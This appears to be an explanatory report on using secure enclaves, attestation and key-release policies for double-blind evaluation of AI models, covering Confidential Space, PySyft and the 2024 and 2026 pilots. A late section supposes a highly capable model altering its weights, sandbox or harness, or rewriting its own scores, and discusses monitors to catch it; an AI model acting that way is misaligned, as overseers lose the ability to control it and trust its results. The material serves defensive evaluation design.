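# Secure enclaves for AI evaluation and audit: access control and governance

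## Why evaluators and developers need a protected place to run a test

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Its memory stays encrypted, and the company that operates the machine cannot read or alter the computation. Engineers also call an enclave a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the wider field confidential computing. Enclaves are useful for AI evaluation because they allow double-blind evaluations, in which an outside organisation tests a private model without seeing it and the model's owner does not see the test.

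Three parties have an interest in testing a language model. The developer owns the model and wants to keep its weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) and inference code secret. The evaluator, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit, owns a thousand prompts that probe whether a model will help with a cyberattack, and does not want anyone who trains models to read them. The regulator owns neither the model nor the prompts but wants to rely on the score.

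### Who takes the risk

Without an enclave, an outside evaluator can test a model in two ways. It can send prompts through the developer's API, the interface through which customers' programs reach the model, but the prompts then arrive on the developer's servers in plain text. Or the developer can hand over the weights, and the evaluator can run the model on its own machines. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that high-stakes outside testing has historically meant one or the other. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that one side has therefore always had to accept the risk.

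Evaluators risk having their tests contaminated. A model that has trained on the test questions can score well by recall, so its score is weak evidence of what it can do. This can happen without anyone cheating. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that 42% of the published benchmarking papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers used an ordinary interface whose terms let the company learn from conversations. The survey counted 4.7 million leaked samples from 263 benchmarks. Those models are old now, but test data can still leak this way wherever a developer trains on the prompts it receives. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found strong signs of leakage in about half of 31 models, and a further result that contamination inflates the scores of larger models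 more.

Sharing a model's weights is risky for the developer because whoever holds a copy has the product, including any dangerous abilities, and the developer can't take the copy back. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received the unencrypted weights of a frontier model so that the evaluator could keep its benchmark private. Evaluators with that kind of access tend to be the developer's own employees or to have a long relationship with it.

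### What each side hides and what each side needs

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a position paper by Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), gives the fullest account of the conflict. In its definition, $P_M$ is the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ is the information that the evaluator requires from the owner to do its work. There is a privacy problem if these sets overlap ($P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$). Similarly, $P_E$ is the information that the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and $R_M$ is the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. The problem is mutual if these sets also overlap ($P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$). "Information" here includes facts, files, access to a model, and assurances, such as the assurance that a secret has stayed secret.

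The overlap on the developer's side is large. The table condenses the reasons that Bucknall and colleagues give.

| What the developer holds | Why it may hide it | Why the evaluator may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal activations | Cost of training, theft, misuse | Stronger methods than reading the model's replies |
| Architecture and training methods | Rivals could copy them | They help explain why a behaviour appeared |
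| Training data | Cost, privacy law, exposure to copyright claims | To tell reasoning from recall |
| Exact version of the model | Freedom to swap versions; clues to the design | A result holds only for the version under test |
| A version without safeguards | Harm and embarrassment if it leaks | To find the most that the model can do |
| Probabilities of each next word | Outsiders can infer parts of the design from them | Fewer repeated runs for the same precision |

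The evaluator also needs to protect its test data, which may itself be dangerous in fields such as cybersecurity, and it may want to hide its methods and metrics. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen affair, in which software detected the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and changed the car's behaviour in response. They think Volkswagen probably could not have written this software without detailed knowledge of the test. An AI developer would not need such sophisticated software, since it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the system throughout.

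The developer needs to know that the evaluator stays within the agreed bounds and protects whatever it has received, but it has no real need to see the prompts. At present the obvious way to check is to watch the evaluator work, which exposes the prompts. Any other source of the same assurance would resolve this half of the conflict. The developer's need to keep its weights secret is harder to meet. An evaluator who only wants the model's replies can do without a copy of the weights, but one who studies the model's internals needs access to what the developer wants to hide. A protected computer helps that evaluator only as far as it can write its analysis in advance and make do with a summary at the end.

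Bucknall and colleagues consider two arguments that some people make for giving evaluators less secrecy. One is that the public should be able to scrutinise the tests. They find this compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, or that secrecy could vary with how sensitive the subject is. These suggestions seem to answer the objection only partly, because a protected computer hides bad tests as well as good ones.

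The other argument is that a developer who knows the evaluator's method can help. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an evaluator with deeper access could find most of this alone, and that independence is worth having to rediscover some of what the developer already knows.

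### Why promises leave a gap

Developers and evaluators have long relied on contracts and on "zero data retention", a promise that the developer's servers will not keep the data that passes through them. These may well work, but the evaluator cannot check. Isaac and colleagues say that they have kept outside prompts confidential for years. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether developers apply such policies to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that they do. Trask and colleagues add that an honest developer can still leak data by accident, when a log that should not exist ends up in a training set. A contract lets the evaluator sue if it discovers a leak, but it cannot undo the damage to the benchmark.

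Benchmark owners seem to take the risk of leaks seriously. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, evaluated OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully private one, because any set that passes through a commercial API could leak.

Developers' bargaining power widens the gap. Outside evaluation has rested on voluntary agreements, so a developer who dislikes the evaluator's terms can walk away without penalty. In September 2026, the heads of six large technology companies signed a document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that, without uniform rules, evaluators still face a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess and possible conflicts of interest. The older arrangements are also slow. They involve lengthy legal agreements, visits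 to secure facilities and limits on the questions researchers may ask, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025).

A neutral third party could hold both secrets and run the test. Rajore and colleagues list this as one of the standard arrangements. Bucknall and colleagues also consider it, but caution that developers would have to give up some control and that someone would have to make sure the third party was honest. An enclave is meant to do the same job using a machine.

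### What an enclave guarantees

Renting a computer in a data centre ordinarily means trusting the company that runs it. Trask and colleagues distinguish two ways the company could abuse that trust, and an enclave addresses both. The company could read the data, or it could run a different program from the one its customer asked for and send back false results.

To keep others from reading the data in an enclave, the chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how the chip encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them. An administrator who copies the memory therefore gets ciphertext.

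The answer to the other abuse takes more steps, and begins with a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint. As the enclave loads its software, the system takes the hash of each layer, and these hashes are the enclave's measurements. (The word has nothing to do with measuring how well a model performs.)

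A measurement on its own proves nothing to someone far away. Mark Bursell, executive director of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, gives an example in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. Suppose he asks a colleague to run a program in an enclave because he does not trust the colleague not to tamper with it. The colleague reports having done so, but Bursell cannot rely on that report because it comes from the person he distrusts.

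So the report has to come from the chip. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public key. The chip signs the measurements, and the signed report is called an attestation. Our evaluator checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the measurements match those expected for the agreed software. If both checks pass, it can send its prompts. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.

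A hardware attestation only identifies the software. It contains no assurances about a model's fairness, robustness or performance, though RAND also uses the word "attestation" for those. It also doesn't establish that the software is safe to use. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip had signed its report. Someone the parties trust therefore has to read the software that the attestation identifies.

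An enclave does not entirely remove the need for trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break its guarantees. This is much better than relying on the operator alone, but researchers have also found attacks on the hardware that don't require collusion.

The hardware shields a customer from the operator, but a double-blind evaluation also requires shielding the developer and the evaluator from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate how this can work with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, reports whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation, then send their numbers. In an evaluation, a model and a set of prompts replace the two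 balances. This is harder in practice because each side also brings code, parts of which it may want to keep secret from the other.

### Controlling where information goes

The idea behind this arrangement predates its use for language models. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) start from what they call the copy problem, which is that people who share information can no longer control what the recipient does with it. Structured transparency is the attempt to settle beforehand exactly who receives which information, and for what use, so that the parties can share an answer without sharing everything used to produce it.

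*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* splits the task into five parts and illustrates them with a letter. Input privacy is the envelope, which keeps others from reading the letter on the way. Output privacy means leaving out whatever the recipient should not be able to infer. Input verification is the signature. Output verification is the wax seal, which shows that nobody has tampered with the letter. Flow governance concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement, and is illustrated by a safe with a combination lock.

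For the three parties, the hardware meets only some of the scheme's requirements. Encrypted memory provides most of the input privacy for both the weights and the prompts. Attestation provides part of the verification by showing which program handled them, but it doesn't show whether the weights belong to the model that the developer sells to the public. The hardware also does not ensure output privacy, because the enclave will run the agreed program even if that program sends the developer every prompt with its reply. People have to handle flow governance.

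### Why not compute on encrypted data?

Two cryptographic methods promise similar secrecy without special chips. With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts its prompts, the developer's server computes on the ciphertext without decrypting it, and only the evaluator can read the reply. With secure multi-party computation, the two sides run the model jointly and exchange scrambled messages at every stage. The main obstacle is that both are slow. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, needed 94.5 seconds on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, to process a prompt of 128 private tokens (word fragments) with Llama-3-8B, and 25.3 seconds on eight. At the single-chip speed, our evaluator's thousand prompts would take 26 hours to process before the model began to reply, and Llama-3-8B has 8 billion parameters, where frontier models, according to Trask and colleagues, are growing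 past the trillions. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, reported a slower 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on the same kind of chip. Their design treats the weights as public and assumes that the server follows the protocol, so it would not suit a developer who wants to keep the weights secret or an evaluator who distrusts the developer. For multi-party computation, Rajore and colleagues measured 12.3 seconds per sample with Llama2-7B, against 0.054 seconds in an enclave, which was itself only about 1% slower than no protection at all. The full test of 5,153 samples would have sent some 199,000 gigabytes between the parties, against 26 for the enclave. They call this overhead tractable, and for a small model and a short test it may be. But *SecureRouter* (2026) still reports more than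 60 seconds for BERT-base, a far smaller model that takes under one second unprotected. Multi-party computation also assumes that both sides know the model's architecture, which developers often hide.

### What the hardware leaves open

Enclaves are the practical choice for now, then, and they have had trials with Anthropic in 2024 and Google DeepMind in 2026. Beers and Toner concluded from the earlier trial that developers can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. That was early, since the trial used a public model and public data. It also moves the argument to a set of decisions that no chip can make:

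1. Who approves a run? In the procedure of Trask and colleagues, code runs only after both the developer and the evaluator have agreed to it. Each can therefore block the other, and the regulator has no vote unless someone gives it one.
2. Who may change the rules once the parties have agreed on them, and do the others find out before their secrets are inside?
3. Which results come out? The parties might release one average score or every reply, to one of them or to both. A regulator would want enough detail to judge the score, and each extra detail may give away something about the prompts or the model.
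4. What evidence remains? The developer and the evaluator can check the attestation while the enclave is running. The regulator may arrive months later, when the enclave no longer exists.
5. Who hosts the enclave? The host launches it and pays for it, and according to Trask and colleagues gains one special power, to switch it off. A developer who hosts could end a run that was going badly.

Apart from these five decisions, somebody has to settle whether anyone has the legal authority to make a developer take part. In the deployments Beers and Toner describe, the model's owner could refuse any question a researcher proposed, and better privacy technology doesn't change that. They want legislation as a backstop, so that owners have to comply with important research they would rather decline. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted duty to submit to evaluation could reverse the imbalance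 and leave the developer's model exposed.

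## How an attestation decides who gets the keys

The developer and the evaluator can each keep their secrets on somebody else's storage before a run if they encrypt them first and hold on to the decryption keys. Each sends its key to the enclave only after an attestation has passed checks written by the key's owner, a process called key release. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) distinguishes systems that check the security of the server before granting keys from more complete ones that also check the identity of the application. An evaluation needs the more complete kind because a genuine enclave can still run a program that copies the prompts.

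### From the chip to the key

The process starts while the machine boots. Each layer of software takes the hash of the next layer before handing over control, and adds that hash to a register. Software can't overwrite the register. It can only extend it, which means joining the new hash $m$ to the old value and hashing the two together:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Changing any layer, or the order in which the layers load, changes the final value.

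Some inputs can bypass this chain. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed a system that Meta built to summarise WhatsApp messages inside enclaves, and found 28 issues before launch, eight of high severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one, the system loaded environment variables (settings that a program reads as it starts) after taking the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used such a setting to load malicious code, and the attestation would still have passed. In another, the measurement left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, so a malicious host could have presented a fake device with access to the enclave's memory. Meta fixed both issues.

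Once the software has loaded, the chip signs a report of the measurements. The report also has room for 64 bytes that the enclave fills in on request, and these do two jobs. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, who designed an enclave for parties that distrust each other, write the report as

$$\rho = \text{Attest}(\mu, H(pk), n)$$

where $\mu$ is the measurement, $pk$ is a public key that the enclave has generated for itself, and $n$ is a nonce, a random number that the party doing the checking has just made up. Their prototype hashes the nonce and the public key separately. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so together they fill the space exactly.

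The nonce proves that the report is new. WhatsApp's system originally had none. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and session keys, then run a fake server anywhere that users' phones would have trusted indefinitely. Meta now puts a random value from each connection into the report.

The public key $pk$ ties the report to one particular session. The evaluator can encrypt its decryption key to $pk$, so that only the enclave that produced the report can recover that key. Without $pk$ in the report, a dishonest host could forward a genuine report from an enclave and receive the secrets on its own machine.

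### The rule for releasing a key

Before doing so, the evaluator compares the report with its reference values and its other requirements. Its full rule, and the developer's, can be written as one formula. Party $i$ releases its key only if

$$\text{release}_i = \text{valid}(\rho) \wedge \text{fresh}(n_i) \wedge (\mu \in A_i) \wedge (v \geq v_i^{\min}) \wedge (\text{debug} = \text{off}) \wedge (h = H(\sigma))$$

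Here $\text{valid}(\rho)$ means that the signature traces back to a genuine chip, and $\text{fresh}(n_i)$ means that the report contains party $i$'s own nonce. $A_i$ is the set of measurements party $i$ accepts, $v$ is the chip's firmware version, and $v_i^{\min}$ is the oldest version party $i$ accepts. The last term compares $h$, the hash of the policy the enclave loaded, with the hash of $\sigma$, the policy the parties agreed on.

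Every value used to decide whether to release the keys has to come from a source that an attacker can't forge. WhatsApp's system checked the firmware version, but it used the version that the firmware itself supplied in the attestation report. Old firmware with a known vulnerability could have supplied a newer version number. AMD also puts the version in a signed certificate, and Meta fixed the problem by reading it from there.

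A run needs the weights and the prompts, so it needs both keys:

$$\text{run} = \text{release}_{\text{developer}} \wedge \text{release}_{\text{evaluator}}$$

Each owner therefore has a veto that it can use without giving a reason, but only until it releases its key. After that, the enclave holds the key in memory, and an owner who changes its mind depends on the host to switch the machine off, unless the agreed program has a way to abort. The regulator has no key to withhold, but it would get a veto if the other two parties encrypted the prompts a second time under a key that the regulator holds.

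### Two policies in Confidential Space

Google's Confidential Space, which Google DeepMind used for its 2026 pilot, is a commercial service built around this kind of rule. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* divides the work into three roles. Data collaborators own the secrets and decide who may use them. The workload author writes the program and packs it into a container image, a file that also holds everything the program needs to run. The workload operator launches the machine and has full administrative control over the cloud project around it, but no access to the data. One organisation can take several roles, though Google describes the arrangement as most secure when the roles belong to three separate parties who distrust each other.

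Usually, an attestation service checks the attestation report on the owners' behalf and issues a token, a signed list of claims about the machine and its software. The program presents this token to a gatekeeper that each owner has configured with its own conditions, and gets temporary access to the owner's files or keys if every condition holds. In Google's *Secure shared data in use with Confidential Space*, a tutorial about two banks, the claims must satisfy both banks' conditions.

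A second tutorial, Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space*, is closer to an evaluation. Primus owns an image classifier and writes the program that runs it, and Secundus operates the machine. Primus sets conditions on what runs (one exact container image), where it runs (a supported version of Confidential Space) and who runs it (Secundus's account). When Secundus substitutes its own container image, the gatekeeper rejects the token and the model stays locked. Only Primus has a policy in this tutorial, but an evaluator in Secundus's position would need one too, because Primus wrote the code.

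Suppose the developer writes the program and the evaluator operates the machine. The table gives a policy for each, using claims from Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*.

| Claim | Developer requires | Evaluator requires |
|---|---|---|
| `hwmodel` (type of processor protection) | `INTEL_TDX` | `INTEL_TDX` |
| `dbgstat` (debugging) | `disabled-since-boot` | `disabled-since-boot` |
| `support_attributes` (status of the operating system) | includes `STABLE` | includes `STABLE` |
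| `cc_mode` (protection on the graphics processor) | `ON` | `ON` |
| `image_digest` (hash of the program's image) | the image it built | the same image, after review |
| `cmd_override`, `env_override` (changes by the operator) | none | no condition, as it is the operator |
| `google_service_accounts` (who runs it) | the evaluator's account | the evaluator's account |
| `project_id` (where it runs) | no condition | the evaluator's own project |

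The two policies differ because the owners fear different people. The developer worries about the operator, who could leave the image untouched but change the program's settings at launch. The WhatsApp system was vulnerable in this way. Confidential Space lists the operator's changes in the token, but they stop a run only if the owner writes a condition about them, and the policy in Google's tutorial for model owners has none. The evaluator worries about the author because, without the last two conditions, the developer could launch a second copy of the approved image in its own project and have the prompts delivered there.

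The first row matters because Confidential Space also runs on AMD's older SEV technology, which Google's tutorial uses. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of enclaves in public clouds, excludes that version from its comparison because it doesn't protect the enclave's memory from alteration and relies entirely on a security module that the cloud provider manages.

Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, reviewed the service for Google on behalf of the security firm NCC Group. They found nothing above low severity in 34 person-days. But they warned that an owner who leaves out the condition on `STABLE` may admit a debug version of the operating system, on which the operator can log in and steal the token. Google's documentation mentions the claim, but they thought readers might not realise how important it is. No existing control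 guarded against the mistake. An owner who includes the conditions in both the second and third rows of the table has two safeguards against it.

Some terms of the general rule have no obvious counterpart in Google's list. The list has no claim for the hash of an agreed policy, so the parties would have to put the policy inside the image, where `image_digest` covers it. It also has no claim for the version of the processor's firmware, which leaves that check to the attestation service. In the usual set-up, freshness depends on the token's expiry, which comes after an hour in Google's sample. Pey and colleagues built a program that sent its own token out of the enclave, then used a computer elsewhere to exchange the token for valid credentials. They reported this for information only, since an attacker first has to get the token out, but it is another reason to read the program before approving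 it. An owner who wants a stricter check can have the program request a token for the owner directly. Google Cloud recommends deriving the token's nonce from the encrypted connection between the owner and the enclave, so that the token can't be used on any other connection.

### Pinning an image or trusting a signer

Both policies above pin the program to one exact image. Google also lets owners accept any image signed with a key they trust, through a claim called `image_signatures`. Someone other than the owner can then enlarge $A_i$ by signing more images, whereas pinning limits it to a short list of known hashes.

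Pinning means the code an owner reviewed is the code that runs. But every bug fix changes the hash, so both owners have to review the change and edit their policies before the next run. With a trusted signer, fixes go through at once, but so does any other code signed by the signer or by someone who has stolen the signing key. Pinning seems clearly better for a single evaluation, when the software only has to stay the same for a few days. A programme that tests new models every week might prefer signatures, and could require both sides to sign the same image.

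Another claim gives the address from which the machine downloaded the image. It is a poor substitute for either option, because whoever controls the address can replace the file.

Even an owner who pins the program usually trusts a signer for the operating system. The condition on `STABLE` accepts any version that Google currently gives that label. Google supports these versions for about six months and can withdraw the label sooner if it discovers a critical vulnerability. Starting in April 2027, it will also remove the label automatically when support ends. Another label, `LATEST`, lasts for about a month. Google advises against requiring it for long runs, because a program fails attestation at its next token renewal if a new version has come out since it started. Google recommends requiring a label rather than a fixed version number, which makes sense for security patches but also lets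 Google change which operating system versions the parties' policies accept without asking them.

### How much of the machine the report covers

A valid report may still leave out most of the software. Thijsman and colleagues distinguish four levels of attestation:

- AL1 covers the processor and its security engine.
- AL2 covers the firmware that protects the memory and starts the virtual machine.
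- AL3 covers the kernel, the core of the operating system inside the enclave.
- AL4 covers everything else, including the application.

They write that attestations in use, in their most basic form, focus on the first two. The evaluator needs all four because the program that reads its prompts is at the top.

Eisoldt and colleagues found that customers of the large clouds often couldn't fully verify their machines. On Amazon's AMD machines, the measurement covered only the virtual firmware. Customers could rebuild and check the firmware, but not the operating system, because a closed Amazon tool modifies each image before launch. On Microsoft's AMD machines, a closed software layer sat between the customer and the chip. It requested the report once at startup and then handed out the stored copy, so customers couldn't put a nonce in it. They concluded that all the major providers keep control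 of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust, which contradicts the purpose of confidential computing. The study dates from early 2025, when Microsoft was already developing an open version of its layer, so some details may have changed.

The four levels describe the main processor, but most of a large language model's computation runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory and attestation. If the owners check only the main processor, the weights and prompts could pass into a GPU with its protections off. Confidential Space puts the claims about both chips in one token. The condition on `cc_mode` covers the GPU and must require exactly `ON`. NVIDIA's chips also have a `DEVTOOLS` mode for programmers, which follows the same workflow with security disabled, so a successful test run is little evidence that the protections are on.

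Confidential Space supports only one GPU per machine. That was enough for the pilot, in which Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. They expect larger models to need clusters of enclaves joined by encrypted connections. Each machine in the cluster would presumably have to pass these checks before receiving its share of the weights.

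### Reproducible builds and the choice of verifier

Even if the attestation report covers everything and the measurement matches, the evaluator still needs to know which software produces that measurement. If only the developer can build the image, the evaluator has no way to connect the hash the developer gave it to the source code it has read.

Reproducible builds solve this by ensuring that the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit, so anyone can rebuild the software and compute the reference value. Trask and colleagues point out that not everyone needs to do so. All honest rebuilders get the same value, so one who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. This check doesn't cover the firmware inside the processor, which is closed, so everybody has to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because the firmware is the same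 for all customers, which makes it hard for an operator to use against one of them.

Their pilot fell short of this standard. Google publishes the source code and reference values for the Confidential Space operating system, and outsiders validate its build process. But nobody else can reproduce the individual builds, because they take Google's private signing keys as an input. Some of Google's code for running the model was also closed to inspection. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which handled the prompts, knew this and accepted it. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress toward full reproducibility but still finds it difficult.

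The second concession in the pilot was that Google's services signed and verified the attestation. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, each participant verifies it directly, without a central service. Google also ran the cloud and owned the model, so the evaluator depended on the developer's parent company for assurance that the developer could not read the evaluator's prompts. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google. The arrangement may have been reasonable for a first trial between willing partners, but a regulator should hesitate to rely on it.

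A middle course is to use Intel Trust Authority, a verifier run by Intel, which Confidential Space supports on machines with Intel's TDX. Pey and colleagues concluded that this removes the need for implicit trust in Google, but their own analysis of possible attacks seems less reassuring. Intel's service downloads reference values that Google stores and signs, so an insider who compromised that store could get the service to accept altered firmware. An outside verifier therefore makes it harder for Google to cheat alone, but it still checks the machine against Google's reference values. To verify the machine independently, the evaluator would need reference values that it, or somebody it trusts, had rebuilt from source.

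It is more work for evaluators to verify an attestation themselves. They have to check the chain of certificates up to the chip's manufacturer, check whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them, track which firmware versions are safe, and compare every measurement against its expected value. A small nonprofit may reasonably pay someone else to do this, as long as it isn't the company under test.

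### Giving the keys to a separate authority

The owners can also delegate the whole decision to a separate key-release authority. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a reference architecture that does this for running one company's private model on another's data. The model's owner encrypts the weights and specifies the approved measurements. The authority holds the reference values, the policy and the key store, and gives the model's keys only to software that passes the checks. The data's owner controls the inputs, where the outputs go and what the logs keep. By default the authority has no administrative access to the machines, and the operator who runs them never sees the keys. The operator can still delete the job or refuse to schedule it.

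NVIDIA says this design doesn't protect against a malicious program from the model's owner, an application that logs the data it handles, or a corrupt administrator at the key-release authority. The first two would worry our evaluator most. NVIDIA suggests that the parties can usually agree on signed files, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's source code. It reserves source review, outside audits and reproducible builds for cases that need high assurance. A double-blind evaluation is surely such a case, and the parties would have to put both the weights and the evaluator's prompts behind the authority's checks.

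An authority that belonged to neither side could employ people who know which claims to check, which would make the omissions that Pey and colleagues worry about less likely. It could also keep a record of every release for a regulator, or a regulator might take on the role itself. But a single dishonest administrator there could release both secrets, whereas owners who run their own gatekeepers mostly endanger their own secrets.

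### What happens after the launch

These checks concern the software that the machine loaded, and don't by themselves detect later changes. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could still help with tests of highly capable models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its weights, sandbox or harness (the program that feeds it questions and records its answers), the enclave's hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would halt immediately.

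In the procedure described, the enclave measures each layer as it loads and does not measure it again, so the recorded hash stays the same if a program later changes in memory. If an administrator with a remote login can change the code unnoticed, so can a model that gets the same access. In the pilot, the weights entered the enclave after it had started, so they would need a separate check, for instance by a program that compares their hash with an agreed value before using them.

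Some hardware supports measurement at run time. Intel's TDX has one register for the state at launch and four that software can extend later, the last of which can record events after boot. A monitoring program could hash every file before it runs and add the result to that register. If a model then managed to run a new program, it would leave a trace it could not erase, and an owner who requested another report would see an unexpected value.

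This still wouldn't cause an immediate halt, because somebody has to request the new report and something has to act on it. An owner can refuse to renew the enclave's access, but the enclave keeps whatever it has already decrypted. The monitor also has to cover more than the programs. A model with access to the harness's files could rewrite its own scores without running any new code, and the program hashes would stay the same.

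To get the behaviour Trask and colleagues have in mind, the parties would need ordinary defences inside the enclave. They could make the software read-only, keep the model in a sandbox apart from the harness, and add a monitor that stops the machine when it detects a forbidden change. AMD's SEV-SNP has four privilege levels within a virtual machine, so the monitor could run at a higher level than everything it watches. If the launch measurement included the monitor, both owners could confirm from the attestation that it was in place when they released their keys.

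## How two organisations approve a computation

The owners can use a valid attestation to confirm that an enclave is running the software they agreed on, but they first have to agree on it. OpenMined's PySyft is a program for managing that agreement, and the trials with Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used it.

The enclave loads PySyft at launch, along with the operating system and drivers, so the attestation covers all of these. The code for a particular test arrives later, and PySyft runs it only when both sides have approved it. The parties can therefore negotiate and revise the test without launching a new machine with a new measurement. But the launch measurement doesn't include the test code, so they have to trust PySyft to enforce their approvals.

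### One request from start to finish

Suppose our evaluator wants to run its thousand prompts on the developer's model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al., 2024) describes a procedure in which each organisation runs a "Datasite", a server that holds its secret assets and controls how others use them. The owner places a mock asset next to each secret, with the same format and interface but invented contents. The developer's mock might be a small program that accepts text and returns gibberish. The evaluator's might be five made-up questions in the same columns as the real thousand.

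Mocks let one organisation write software for another's private files without seeing them, which was a problem OpenMined met in its earlier projects. A researcher on either side can write the evaluation in Python, test it on the mocks and fix most of the bugs before anyone's secrets are at risk. Some bugs will remain, because a mock model won't refuse a question or run out of memory unless its author programmed it to. Errors in the real run are also hard to investigate, since an error message may contain part of a private prompt.

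The researcher then submits the code with three kinds of policy, which state how it may use the secrets. For our evaluator, they might say:

- Input policy: the code may read one version of the weights and one file of prompts.
- Output policy: one table of scores may leave, and only the evaluator receives it.
- Runtime policy: the code runs once, in an enclave that has passed attestation.

Each side independently reviews the code, policies and settings for the run. The 2024 procedure did not restrict the code, which could import third-party packages. This is convenient for the researcher but makes review harder, because a single import can add thousands of lines that reviewers must either read or trust. Reviewers who are satisfied sign the code digitally. A signature covers the exact text, so any later edit needs new signatures. Both sides can consult a shared log of every action in the project.

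Once both organisations have signed, the researcher can start the run. The Datasites send the weights and prompts to the enclave over encrypted channels, the enclave computes the result, and PySyft delivers it to whoever the parties have authorised. The enclave then deletes what remains and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues describe a different order in 2026. Each side checks the attestation, uploads its secrets and code together, and then reviews the other side's code. Mocks are optional because an owner whose model has a standard interface can name that interface instead. PySyft still runs nothing until both sides approve, so an owner keeps a veto even after its secret is inside the enclave. Control over key release alone would not provide this veto. But the veto depends on PySyft working correctly. If a flaw let unapproved code run, both secrets would already be in the enclave and exposed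 to that code. The 2024 order seems safer when the code is new or the parties barely know each other, because owners could reject the code before sending anything.

Approving each run separately also lets the evaluator count the runs. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading developer tested 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published only the best. Our evaluator would at least know how many times the developer had run its test.

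### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined first tried the procedure across two organisations in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). The trial used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published years earlier, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

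Each organisation set up a small cluster of servers for its Datasite. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. To connect the two clusters and the enclave, the organisations had to open their firewalls to each other's traffic, and both had to approve every connection. OpenMined now lists avoiding new firewall openings among the practical problems that academic work on privacy technology has mostly overlooked.

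With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the other 26 minutes and 52 seconds writing and approving the evaluation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues attribute even the 71 seconds to immature engineering, and they want future research to focus on shortening the time people take to reach agreement.

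The 4% figure is specific to this pilot. GPT-2 can answer five questions almost instantly, but running a thousand prompts on a large model in the enclave could take hours, while reviewing the code would take about as long as it did for five. Human time could then be the smaller share. However, this review was about as easy as a review can be, because the model was public, the reviewers could read all of the code, and a mistake would have harmed nobody. A reviewer whose error could expose an unreleased model would surely want more than half an hour.

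The measured time also excludes how long each organisation needed to get internal permission to take part. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues proposed to judge the pilot partly by this, but they published no figure for it. It would be the first figure to ask for, since a call like this one can only begin after the lawyers and security teams have finished.

### Why the reviewers struggled

Participants reported that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. If an evaluator wants to know whether the developer can read its prompts, someone has to work out the answer from the hashes, certificates and version numbers in an attestation.

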